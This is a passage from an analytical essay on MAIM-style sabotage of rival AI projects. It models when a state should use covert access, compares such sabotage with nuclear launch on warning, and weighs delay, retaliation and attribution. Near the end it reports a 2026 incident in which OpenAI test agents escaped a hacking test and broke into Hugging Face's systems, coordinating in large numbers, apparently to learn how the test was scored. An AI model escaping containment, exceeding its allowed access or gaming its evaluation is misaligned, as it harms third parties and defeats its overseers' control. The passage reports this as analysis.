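Other kinds of hardening take much less time than excavation. Wildeford and Delaney mention spreading training over several sites, which would leave an attacker no single building to destroy. The commenter who replied to them described an even faster option, "effective hardening", which means threatening all-out retaliation for any attack on an AI project. A president could announce that threat in an afternoon. It would greatly increase the harm an attacker could expect to suffer, though the data center would be just as easy to hit. A rival that expected such an announcement might want to act before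 its target made it. The commenter thought the option plausible and destabilizing.

### How secret access expires

Quiet sabotage usually depends on a way into the rival's systems, such as an insider or an unpatched software flaw. The rival can close it at any time, often without knowing who was using it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models when an attacker should use such access. The attacker wants to save it for an occasion that matters, but the target may close the way in before then.

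They describe each means of access by two probabilities. Persistence is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker leaves it alone. Stealth is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now. The attacker knows this year's stakes but only the probabilities of different stakes in later years. It therefore chooses a threshold and uses its access in any year when the stakes reach that threshold.

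The value of the access under a given threshold is

V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

where *q* is the chance that a year's stakes reach the threshold, *G* is the average gain in such years, *P* is persistence, *S* is stealth, and *w* discounts future gains, usually 0.9 a year. In their example a die decides the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. If persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.4, using the access every year is worth 5.47 and waiting for a 6 is worth only 2.94. The best policy is to use it on a 3 or higher, which is worth 5.77.

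Persistence favors waiting, because an attacker whose access will still be there next year can hold out for a better occasion. Stealth favors acting now, because an attacker that can use its access repeatedly loses little by using it. The best choice also depends on how stakes are distributed. Axelrod and Iliev repeat the example with stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, because the largest events in international affairs matter far more than ordinary ones. The table applies their formula to both sets of stakes, with stealth set to half of persistence.

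| Persistence | Best threshold, stakes 1 to 6 | Best threshold, stakes 1 to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 (every year) | 1 (every year) |
| 50% | 2 (5 years in 6) | 4 (4 years in 6) |
| 80% | 3 (4 years in 6) | 8 (3 years in 6) |
| 100% | 4 (3 years in 6) | 16 (2 years in 6) |

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, fits the first two ideas. It relied on several unknown software flaws, so a repair to any of them might have stopped it from working. Its designers went to great lengths to hide it, and the plant did not discover the attack for 17 months. The model predicts early use when persistence is low, stealth is fairly good and the stakes are high, and Stuxnet was apparently used early.

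A recursion would be a rare event with enormous stakes, so the model implies that a government should save its best access for one. Abecassis asks why, apart from export controls, states are not already seen threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects. Part of the answer may be that some have the means and are waiting. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low.

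But access to an AI laboratory may not last. Persistence depends partly on how vigilant the target is, and a company about to start a recursion would probably tighten its security first. A rival would then be most likely to lose access when it mattered most. The model doesn't capture this because it treats persistence as fixed and next year's stakes as independent of this year's. The paper acknowledges that the second assumption may fail over very short periods.

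A government under MAIM also has to use its access to watch the rival's research and learn whether a recursion has begun, which makes that access more likely to be lost. Suppose a way into a laboratory has a 90% chance of surviving each year if left untouched and a 60% chance if spies use it. After three years, the untouched access would have a 73% chance of still working, and the access used for spying a 22% chance. A state with several separate ways in could use one for spying and keep the others in reserve. A state with only one would have to choose between spying on the rival and protecting its means of sabotage.

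Axelrod and Iliev also predict that more effort to discover software flaws would make each flaw less persistent, leading attackers to use them sooner. Their evidence from 2014 was reassuring because, over three years, other people independently found only about 3% to 5% of the flaws that researchers had found in two popular web browsers. AI systems that search for flaws could change that, and the companies with the best systems are the ones that rivals would sabotage under MAIM. A laboratory could use its own AI to find and repair the weaknesses that foreign spies rely on.

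The same systems would help attackers find new flaws. Researchers in the browser study found more than 1,200 serious flaws in three years, and companies keep releasing software with new mistakes. An attacker that could replace each lost method of getting in within weeks would feel little pressure to use any of them early. A general decline in its overall access would create pressure, but that decline is probably slower than the loss of any particular method.

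Some means of sabotage remain almost fully effective until someone uses them. In 2010 China halted exports of rare-earth materials, which electronics makers need, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but it and other countries then paid for new mines and factories outside China. Axelrod and Iliev think China gave up a lasting advantage for a small gain. A state that could cut off a rival's chip supplies would be in a similar position, and under the model it would do best to hold back until a recursion was close.

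The paper acknowledges that its model, which has one attacker and a passive target, cannot show how two states would behave if each could sabotage the other. Persistence and stealth are also hard to estimate. In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin offer a rival model that they say needs fewer hard-to-estimate quantities and still fits real cases. Either model would be more useful for thinking through a government's decision about a particular laboratory than for calculating the answer.

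### Which chance is fading fastest

On present evidence, a state can lose secret access to a rival's systems faster than the rival can build a bunker or extend its lead. A routine software update can end that access overnight, and Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for attacks that exploit unknown flaws. Building a bunker takes years. A rival's lead could eventually grow faster than either of these processes, but only after a change in AI research that has not yet happened.

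So the pressure to act early should again be strongest for quiet interference with a rival's systems and weakest for missile strikes. Data centers above ground will probably be as easy to hit next year as they are now, so a government considering bombing one usually has time to keep investigating. The strongest reason to hurry would be the prospect of a public threat of massive retaliation, which could make a strike unthinkable within a day.

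Full automation of AI research could make the order matter less by speeding up the other losses as well. A laboratory with thousands of AI systems working on its software could close the routes into its systems that its rival had kept in reserve, perhaps in the first weeks, while its lead was still small. The rival would then know less about the project and have only conspicuous ways to stop it.

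## How this differs from launch on warning

Under launch on warning, a state fires its missiles on evidence of an incoming attack, before the warheads land. Nuclear planners have worried since the 1950s about a closing window for action, which in their case lasts about half an hour. Critics who call MAIM a hair trigger invite comparison with launch on warning, since people have long used that phrase for missiles kept ready for such a launch. In both cases, a government may act on a false warning because it fears it will be unable to act later.

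### Half an hour to decide

An enemy knows where missiles in fixed silos are, and a large, accurate attack could destroy most of them before anyone fired them. In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor, briefed President Eisenhower on building sensors that would detect an attack early enough to launch the missiles before they were hit, according to declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2019).

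*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the American system worked at the time. Infrared satellites detect a missile's hot exhaust shortly after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile itself some minutes later. The two kinds of sensor measure different things, so whatever fools one will probably not fool the other. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Missiles from submarines can arrive much sooner, and could destroy many of the radars and command posts before the main attack landed.

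Officers assess a warning in up to three conferences. In the first, they decide whether the signal could be a threat. The second brings in senior commanders, who can start protecting their forces. The third brings in the president, and as of October 1980 the United States had never held one.

Satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A 1975 RAND report estimated that once the president decided to launch, missiles would need about seven minutes to reach high altitude. That leaves roughly 20 minutes to detect the attack, assess it, reach the president and get an answer. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide.

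American officials disagreed about whether launch on warning was worth having as an option. William Odom, an Army officer on Brzezinski's staff, argued in 1979 that the warning systems were too unreliable and that the missiles would hit only empty Soviet silos. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, thought the chance of a prompt launch would make the Soviet Union less willing to attack American silos. President Reagan later directed that the United States should not depend on launch on warning, but should leave Soviet planners unsure whether it would launch before their missiles landed. This policy, like American policy on Taiwan, made clear what might trigger a response but left the response itself uncertain.

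### Four false alarms

On November 9, 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way. Data from a simulated attack had leaked into the live computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that runs the warning system, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president aboard. The satellites and radars had detected no launch, and the alert ended. Press reports blamed a technician who had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact fault.

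The next alarm came at 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, when screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. A 46-cent computer chip had failed in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages formatted like real attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip was changing some of the zeros to twos. Officers recognized the mistake within minutes, because the sensors had detected nothing and the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts. The same fault caused another alarm three days later, while NORAD was trying to find it.

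One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recounted that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 3, 1980. The June date fits Gates's story better because of the hour of the first signal that night and because the alarm came from a fault that turned zeros into twos.

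Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had been close to launching, and considered starting the bombers' engines a sensible precaution. But GAO testified four years after its report that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." Scott Sagan, a political scientist, worried about what would have happened if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. That was quite possible, since in March 1980 Soviet submarines fired four missiles in a training exercise, and one at first appeared to be on a path that could reach the United States. If the chip had failed that morning, the officers could not have dismissed the alarm by noting that the sensors had detected nothing.

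The Soviet alarm of September 26, 1983, came in a year when senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike, as documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show. A satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a malfunction. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radars did not confirm the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently caused the false alarm. Much of this account comes from what Petrov recalled years later.

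In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off Norway that could have been a missile from an American submarine. It was a research rocket launched to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Officers activated the briefcase that President Yeltsin would have used to authorize a launch. Within minutes, the rocket's path showed that it was no danger to Russia. Accounts differ on how seriously the Russian command took the alarm.

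Hendrycks and Khoja observe that nuclear deterrence has succeeded even though events have strained its assumptions, as these alarms did. People stopped each alarm by checking it against other evidence, and they had plenty of practice. From January 1979 to June 1980, the United States held 147 conferences on signals that might have been a threat to North America, about one every four days. Four went on to the second stage and none to the third. The crews also watched real missile tests, so they knew what a launch looked like. No intelligence service has comparable experience recognizing an intelligence recursion.

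### The two decisions compared

| | Launch on warning | Sabotage under MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a government may lose by waiting | Its own missiles in silos | Its chance to stop the rival |
| Time to decide | Minutes | Probably weeks or months |
| Evidence | Sensors detect a launch, which either happened or did not | Analysts infer a project's purpose and progress from partial signs |
| What the response achieves | Punishes the attacker but stops none of the warheads in flight | Stops or delays the feared project |
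| Cost of a mistake | Probably nuclear war | Anything from a delayed project to a war |
| Milder steps available | Starting bomber engines, launching command aircraft | Espionage, demands for inspection, covert interference |
| When a mistake comes to light | Within the hour | Possibly never |

Launching on warning would not save the cities or silos under attack. Its value lies mostly in deterring the attack, and deterrence has already failed once missiles are in the air. Sabotage still helps the state that carries it out after deterrence fails, because it can remove the danger. This makes MAIM's threat easier to believe, but it also makes states more tempted to act on a doubtful alarm.

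The cost of a mistake pushes the other way. Suppose that a mistaken nuclear launch would cost a country 1,000, and that in a real attack, firing its silo missiles would be worth 50 more than losing them. With probability *p* that the attack is real, the president should launch only if

p × 50 > (1 − p) × 1,000

which means being more than 95% sure. In the strike-or-wait model, a government considering sabotage needed to be only 29% sure if its window was closing fast, and 67% sure if it was not. Mistaken sabotage should therefore be much more common than mistaken nuclear launches, and much less terrible. Comparing the two as though they were equally dangerous is misleading, except on the top rungs of the escalation ladder.

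The milder steps also differ. Bomber crews can start their engines, and even take off, without harming anyone. American planners around 1960 valued bombers partly because commanders could recall them. They thought it essential never to launch missiles on a false warning, because nobody could recall a missile. Precautions can still alarm the other side. After the 1979 incident, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger."

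Under MAIM, every step on the escalation ladder above espionage damages the rival. A government with an unconfirmed alarm can investigate further, ask for an inspection or prepare its means of sabotage, but it has no real equivalent of starting its bombers' engines. The closest would be protecting its own AI project, which MAIM's proponents advise against.

False nuclear alarms also become apparent when no warheads arrive, and investigators could then find the faults. NORAD changed the format of its test messages, the Air Force told duty officers at Strategic Air Command to compare NORAD's warnings with the sensors' own data before alerting the bombers, and a new $16 million test center kept simulated attacks off the live computers. A government that sabotaged a harmless laboratory might never learn of its mistake, because it would see that the rival had not built superintelligence and could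 easily conclude that the sabotage had worked. Its analysts would then have no reason to correct whatever had misled them, and might trust the same signs more the next time.

### Who can remove the pressure

A nuclear state can itself reduce the pressure to launch quickly by making sure enough of its missiles would survive an attack. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under President Kennedy, reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning, even if that meant building 10,000 missiles. If an attack destroyed 95% of such a force, 500 missiles would remain. A state can get the same result with far fewer missiles by putting them on submarines.

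In the calculation above, firing the silo missiles early was worth 50. If a country had no other means of retaliation, it might be worth 500, and the president should launch once 67% sure that an attack is real. If most of the country's warheads were safe at sea, it might be worth 5, and the president should launch only when 99.5% sure. The country can move warheads to sea without its enemy's permission, and the enemy benefits too, because it is less likely to suffer a mistaken launch.

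Protecting one's missiles can also weaken the enemy's reasons to strike first. Limited evidence suggests that by the late 1960s and early 1970s, Soviet planners thought a preemptive strike was unlikely to succeed because American forces were too widely dispersed. However, states with protected missiles do not always give up the option of a prompt launch. The United States kept it long after acquiring missile submarines, because its war plans called for hitting certain targets quickly.

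Under MAIM, a government stands to lose its rival's vulnerability to sabotage. It cannot protect that vulnerability as it would protect a submarine, because the vulnerability lies in the rival's own buildings, networks and employees. Only the rival can leave them exposed, and it has ordinary reasons to secure them, such as fear of criminals, a third country, or mistaken sabotage.

When a nuclear state protects its missiles, both sides can safely wait longer. Protecting an AI project also lets the state that owns it wait longer, but it gives the rival more reason to hurry.

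A government could try to preserve its chance of success by developing more ways to sabotage the rival, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. But all of them depend on weaknesses in the rival's systems, and a rival that learned of the effort would try to find and fix those weaknesses. An enemy cannot remove the threat from an additional missile submarine by repairing its own systems.

Nuclear deterrence also required each superpower to leave its own cities exposed to retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues draw this parallel by citing the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, which shows that rivals can agree to stay vulnerable. But the treaty required less than MAIM does. Each side gave up a defense that was expensive and might not have worked, and could still protect its weapons as well as it liked. If one side had cheated, the other could have built more missiles to overwhelm the defenses.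 Russia kept its ability to retaliate after the United States left the treaty in 2002. A secret violation of an agreement to leave AI projects exposed might be harder to offset.

Hendrycks and colleagues also mention "joint off-switches," without explaining how they would work. In principle, a shared way to stop each other's projects would come closest to a submarine force. A government that knew it could stop a recursion next month as reliably as today would have no reason to act on today's suspicion. But each state would be giving its rival the power to shut down a major industry, perhaps during an unrelated war, and would have to make sure that the rival had no large stock of chips outside the arrangement. States able to solve those problems could probably agree on limits directly.

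A government acting alone could instead reduce what it would lose if the rival succeeded. Frelinger and Mueller advise the United States to prepare to ride out the arrival of advanced AI, and their advice applies equally to any state that expects to fall behind. One way to prepare is to keep its nuclear forces usable, which Wildeford and Delaney think it probably could. If this cut the loss from a rival's success from 100 to 40 in the strike-or-wait model, the threshold for striking when the window is closing fast would rise from 29% to about 63%, partly because a late strike would no longer be worthwhile.

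Missile submarines may therefore reduce the pressure to sabotage early, as they reduce the pressure to launch on warning. They would not reassure a government that expected superintelligence to find submarines or block missiles. Such a government would consider sabotage partly because it feared losing its retaliatory force, and no protection it could build now would seem good enough.

### Where the two cases converge

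A recursion lasting days rather than months would bring MAIM much closer to launch on warning. Three days is 144 times as long as a missile's flight, but a government would also need far more time to check what was happening. In June 1980, officers at Strategic Air Command needed only minutes to compare their screens with the sensors. Arranging an inspection could take months, and recruiting a spy could take years. If a recursion took a week and the quickest useful check took a month, a government under MAIM would in practice have less time than those officers did, because the recursion would end before the check did.

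Governments that expected so little time might decide in advance, either by authorizing commanders or intelligence agencies to act on certain signs or by programming their own systems to respond automatically. The Soviet Union did something similar in the 1980s with its Perimeter system, because it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. If the leaders were out of contact and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the missiles. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who studied such systems, was uneasy about so much automation.

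Perimeter's trigger was at least hard to mistake. The system may even have relieved some pressure to launch on warning, since Soviet leaders could wait, knowing that someone would retaliate if they died. An automatic response to a suspected recursion would have no explosions to detect, so it would have to rely on the same ambiguous signs that cause false alarms about AI progress. Automation would also remove the human judgment that ended every false alarm described above.

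Sabotage of AI research could set off a nuclear crisis if it hit systems that nuclear forces also used. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it increasingly essential to integrate AI carefully into military command and control. If a state's nuclear commanders came to rely on the same data centers or networks as its AI researchers, sabotage aimed at the research could blind the commanders too. They would have reason to fear a nuclear attack, because planners expect one to begin with the loss of radars and command posts. The state might then have to consider launching on warning, with fewer sensors to check whether the warning was real.

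Nuclear command and commercial AI could share something as mundane as a power supply. In 1981 GAO found that the computers at NORAD's underground headquarters still lacked an uninterruptible one. States could reduce the risk of sabotage being mistaken for a nuclear attack by keeping the two systems separate and telling each other that they had done so. This would be one of the easier precautions to agree on, since neither side gains from such a mistake. Verifying it would be harder, because few governments would let a rival inspect their nuclear command systems.

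### What the longer clock buys

Having more time helps only if officials use it to check, and in one recent case they almost didn't. According to Lillis and Cohen's CNN report (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, an intelligence report circulated in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, citing CNN, reports that an analyst had used a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air before officials examined how the report had been made and discovered the error.

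The evidence for this comes from unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. One source said that the report "almost started a war," and Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) treats the episode as a possible route to human extinction. Both claims depend on how China would have responded to the seizure of one ship, which nobody knows. The episode is still closer to a MAIM alarm than to anything that happened at NORAD. The warning concerned the purpose of a cargo rather than a launch, it arrived as a finished document, and there was no second sensor to contradict it. The officials had more than half an hour, yet they did not ask the most important question until the operation was about to begin.

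If a government does use its time, the benefit depends on how quickly its chance of success declines. Suppose it receives the earlier alarm, which was right 32% of the time, and an immediate strike is 80% likely to work. It could strike now, or wait for an independent check that catches 90% of real recursions and wrongly confirms 10% of harmless projects. With the model's usual losses for each outcome, waiting is better if a later strike would have at least a 44% chance of working. If that chance fell by 10 percentage points a month, the government could wait up to three months for the check. If the target had begun to hide its work and the chance fell by 20 points a month, the government could wait only one month.

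Under launch on warning, checking takes time but does not make the missiles arrive sooner. Under MAIM, checking may make the chance of successful sabotage fall faster, because a government can lose its access by spying, and a demand for inspection warns the target. A government that wants to preserve its chance of success therefore has reason to begin with the quietest checks, even though it would probably learn more from an open inspection.

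## What sabotage would achieve and how the target might respond

The strike-or-wait model assumed that successful sabotage removes the danger for good. Critics doubt that anything short of a major war could do that. If sabotage only delays a rival's project, the government that ordered it will face the same choice again once the rival recovers, and by then the rival may have hidden its work.

### How long a delay would last

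In his MIRI essay, Abecassis concludes that each of the main kinds of attack would slow an AI project without stopping it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference early and go back to the last sound version. An attack on hardware would have to affect chips of different makes, run by different organizations, before anyone cut the power. It would also be hard to hit enough of the equipment with missiles. His benchmark is Stuxnet, a successful operation that still probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have.

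An AI company could make up such a loss quickly. If it doubles its computing power every year, losing 11% of its chips sets it back about two months. An attacker would have to destroy half of them to delay it by a full year.

These figures depend on the company being able to keep buying chips, and the defenders' best argument is that it might not. Hendrycks and colleagues base MAIM on the "relative ease" of sabotage, since computing power is concentrated in a few places and blocking the chip supply would keep the victim from replacing what it lost. Delaney adds that China could tamper with American models, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States afraid to use them for military work. A false claim would take almost no effort, and engineers might need months to satisfy themselves that a model had not been tampered with.

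Wildeford and Delaney answer that a company can rebuild a destroyed data center or move its training elsewhere, and that AI development depends less and less on particular sites. The researchers and the code would also survive the attack. Blocking the chip supply would cause the longest delay but also carry the greatest risk of war, because the most advanced chip factories are in Taiwan and an attack on them could start the conflict that both sides most fear.

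Even a short delay may satisfy the saboteur, because it fears the gap between the two programs more than the rival's progress itself. Delaying the leader by six months would let a follower six months behind catch up. The former leader would then have the same reason to sabotage the follower.

### What repeated delays cost

Suppose a government knows that its rival is racing. Each year there is also a probability *r* that the danger ends in some other way, for instance because the two states reach an agreement. A delay of *D* years is then worth

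s1 × (1 − (1 − r)^D) × L

to the government, where *s1* is the chance that sabotage works and *L* is the loss if the rival wins. The government should act if this exceeds *C*, its own loss from carrying out the sabotage. The table uses the earlier values of 0.8 for *s1* and 100 for *L*, with *r* at 20%. It also supposes that each act has a 5% chance of setting off a serious escalation.

| Delay from each successful act | Highest cost worth paying | Acts needed to gain five years | Chance of at least one serious escalation |
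|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 | 10 | 40% |
| 1 year | 16 | 5 | 23% |
| 2 years | 29 | 3 | 14% |
| 5 years | 54 | 1 | 5% |

At the usual cost of 20, sabotage would have to delay the rival by more than 15 months to be worthwhile. At a cost of 60, the delay would have to exceed six years, but covert interference at a cost of 2 would be worthwhile if it delayed the rival by six weeks. The objection that sabotage only delays a rival is therefore strong against missile strikes and weak against covert interference. A government that could gain only a few weeks at a time would still have reason to sabotage its rival repeatedly.

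Each round would also be harder than the last, because the victim learns how the attacker got in and has a reason to hide what it rebuilds. Like other precautions, this pushes the saboteur to act earlier next time. The 5% in the table is probably too low for later rounds, since a government that has tolerated three attacks may not tolerate a fourth.

Delays from sabotage are most useful if governments use them to negotiate. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a game-theoretic model of two rivals deciding whether to hold back, and concludes that inspections become less effective as AGI seems to get closer, because less time remains to punish a state caught cheating. Delaying both programs would restore some of that time, but a state whose program alone was delayed would have little interest in an agreement that made its setback permanent.

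Abecassis expects MAIM to drift from deterrence by denial toward deterrence by punishment, because governments may turn to harsher threats if delay is not enough. Suppose a state values superintelligence at 1,000, expects to spend 100 on it, and thinks sabotage will cut its chance of success from 60% to 30%. The project still has an expected net value of 200. To deter that state, its rivals would have to threaten at least 200 in further harm, and that harm would have to fall on something other than the project. Strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate, so the drift matters even if nobody carries out the threats.

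Abecassis suggests that delay might deter after all, because leaders dislike losing a huge investment and may hold back even when the expected value favors going ahead. But he also thinks fear could push a government to let its companies race, because any interference might spoil its only chance of winning.

### Attacks on nuclear programs

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981, before it began operating. The raid, often cited as proof that preventive strikes work, had mixed effects, according to Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). It closed off one route to a bomb and left Iraq with a slower and more difficult one, but it also led Iraq to start a secret weapons program that had not existed before. By 1991 Iraq still had no bomb but was close to being able to build one. Its defeat in the Gulf War that year, and the inspections that followed,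 ended the effort.

How much Israel's raid achieved depends on what Saddam Hussein would have done with the reactor, which nobody can know. Israel gained valuable years if he would have used it to make a bomb, but turned a doubtful threat into a real one if he would have left it under international inspection. A government that sabotaged an AI project on an uncertain warning would run the same risk.

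Israel had a clearer success in 2007, when it destroyed a reactor Syria was building. Syria never rebuilt it, though it was poor and would have needed foreign help.

Stuxnet is usually estimated to have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) points out that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during the period when the worm was supposedly at work, though the worm may have slowed that growth. By contrast, Iran dismantled about two thirds of its installed centrifuges under the agreement it signed with the United States and other powers in 2015. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran then expanded its program again.

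The largest attack came in June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, and on June 22 American aircraft struck the enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. A leaked early assessment from the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back a few months, while the Pentagon's spokesman said in July that the setback was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

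The strikes also made Iran's nuclear program harder to monitor. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors lost track of roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Less than a year later, the United States was at war with Iran. The officials who nearly seized a Chinese ship over its supposed nuclear cargo evidently did not think the bombing had settled the matter.

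Defenders of MAIM can fairly say that repeated delays worked. Iran was enriching uranium before Stuxnet, and by June 2025 it still had no bomb. But the measures became more violent, from a worm and the killing of scientists to the bombing of 2025 and then a war, roughly as Abecassis predicts. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

As long as someone will sell it chips, a company can replace them faster than Iran could replace a buried enrichment plant. But AI improves much faster than enrichment technology, so an AI project would lose more of its lead from a year's delay.

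### Whether the target would back down

The threat of sabotage is useless if the target can deter the attack. Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem with MAIM's credibility. The target could threaten to retaliate, or could protect its project so well that an attack would probably fail. They think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

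A saboteur faces retaliation only if the victim can work out whom to blame. Suppose a quiet operation means a loss of 2 for the saboteur, and retaliation a further loss of 60. The expected loss is 8 if the victim has a 10% chance of tracing the attack and 32 if the chance is 50%. In the strike-or-wait model with a closing window and full information, the certainty a government needs before acting is about 4% when nobody can trace the attack, 14% when the chance of tracing is 10%, and 40% when it is 50%. Better investigators on the victim's side would therefore do much to discourage hasty sabotage without threatening anyone.

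For the case of an American lead, Delaney gave 70%, 60% and 60% to the three premises of his forecast. The near-total loss of power that China expects in the first would mean that the Communist Party falls or that China stops being a great power. His figures imply four outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect near-total loss of power | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
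| China delays American AI by six months or more, and the United States presses on | 17% |
| China delays American AI by six months or more, and the United States backs down | 25% |

Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. By his definitions, this delay also happens in the 17% case, so the total chance of such a delay is 42%. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States then gives way.

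The 17% matters more for instability. In those cases China has seriously damaged an important American industry and the United States has refused to stop, so both have to decide how much further to go. The 28% also includes some dangerous cases, because it covers attacks that achieve less than a six-month delay. The strike-or-wait model predicts these cheap, quiet attacks most often, so the probability of some sabotage is above 42%.

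Delaney multiplies the three figures as though they were largely independent, but he also says China is less likely to attack if it expects strong retaliation. A reader who gives the United States only a 30% chance of backing down should therefore also lower the 60% estimate for Chinese attacks.

Delaney's reasons for expecting the United States to give way are mostly political. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI, and a president could present a slowdown as a response to safety worries. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead itself, but a joint slowdown would be easier to accept if China offered to limit its own AI in return. A saboteur that wants the target to back down therefore has to prove that it is restraining its own program.

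The target could also make itself harder to hurt, as Frelinger and Mueller advise the whole American AI industry to do. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview, Mueller compares this with the change in nuclear forces between the 1950s, when each superpower feared a disarming surprise attack, and the late 1960s, when enough weapons would have survived one. Spare chips and duplicate sites would shorten the delay any one attack could cause, which would reduce the temptation to attack. They would not reassure a rival that feared the AI itself, and that rival might then consider attacking something other than data centers.

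### Whether anonymous sabotage can send a message

Hendrycks and Khoja claim that sabotage can deter even if nobody learns who did it. They also claim that a state can use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. These claims are hard to combine, because the rival needs to know who sabotaged it to understand the warning.

| What the saboteur wants | Must the target notice the sabotage? | Must it know who did it? | Must it know why? |
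|---|---|---|---|
| To delay the project | No | No | No |
| To make such projects look like a bad investment | Not necessarily | No | No |
| To mark a red line | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To warn of worse to come | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An anonymous act can therefore serve the first two purposes, but engineers who mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault will repair it and carry on. For the other two purposes, the target must connect the damage to a particular government and a particular decision. If an American laboratory lost a week's training to an unexplained failure, its managers could not tell whether China had any objection or, if it did, whether it objected to the model's size or its military uses.

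Covert sabotage is the second rung of the escalation ladder, and if it stays covert, the rival gets no clear warning. The first clear warning is an overt cyberattack, and by then the saboteur has already taken a much larger risk.

A state could claim responsibility in private. Israel's 2007 raid on Syria's reactor had a similar effect. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, and the silence spared Syria's government the embarrassment that might have forced it to respond. But Syria had little doubt about who had bombed it, whereas the cause of a fault in a computer network would be less clear.

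Anonymous sabotage is tempting because the victim does not know whom to punish, which keeps the saboteur's loss at 2. If the saboteur identifies itself and its loss rises to 20, the certainty it needs to attack when its window is closing rises from 4% to 29%. A government that uses sabotage as a signal should therefore be much more careful about when to attack, which helps stability. Anonymous sabotage is more dangerous, and governments have the most reason to choose it.

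The victim may also blame the wrong party. Wildeford and Delaney warned in 2025 that AI could imitate another country's coding style and ways of communicating, and that an attack might come from AI systems with no clear operator. Something close to the second scenario happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking abilities and some of them escaped the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days after it ended, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. According to METR's investigation in August, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test was scored.

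Neither a government nor anyone at OpenAI had ordered the attack. The victim was an American company, and another American company explained the incident within days, so it caused no international crisis. If the agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory during a dispute over an intelligence recursion, Chinese officials would have seen hundreds of coordinated American AI systems attacking it. An American assurance that a test had gone wrong would have been true, but a saboteur would have offered the same one. To be believed, OpenAI would probably have had to let Chinese investigators read its records.

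Exercises at RAND suggest that officials would be slow to work out who was behind an attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that opens with a cyberattack of unknown origin, later traced to rogue AI agents. The players' response depended on whom they held responsible, and one of their priorities was faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks. In the scenario used for RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China stirs up American anger about AI and then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Over seven games, players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence and sabotage in time to respond.

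### How players behaved in tabletop exercises

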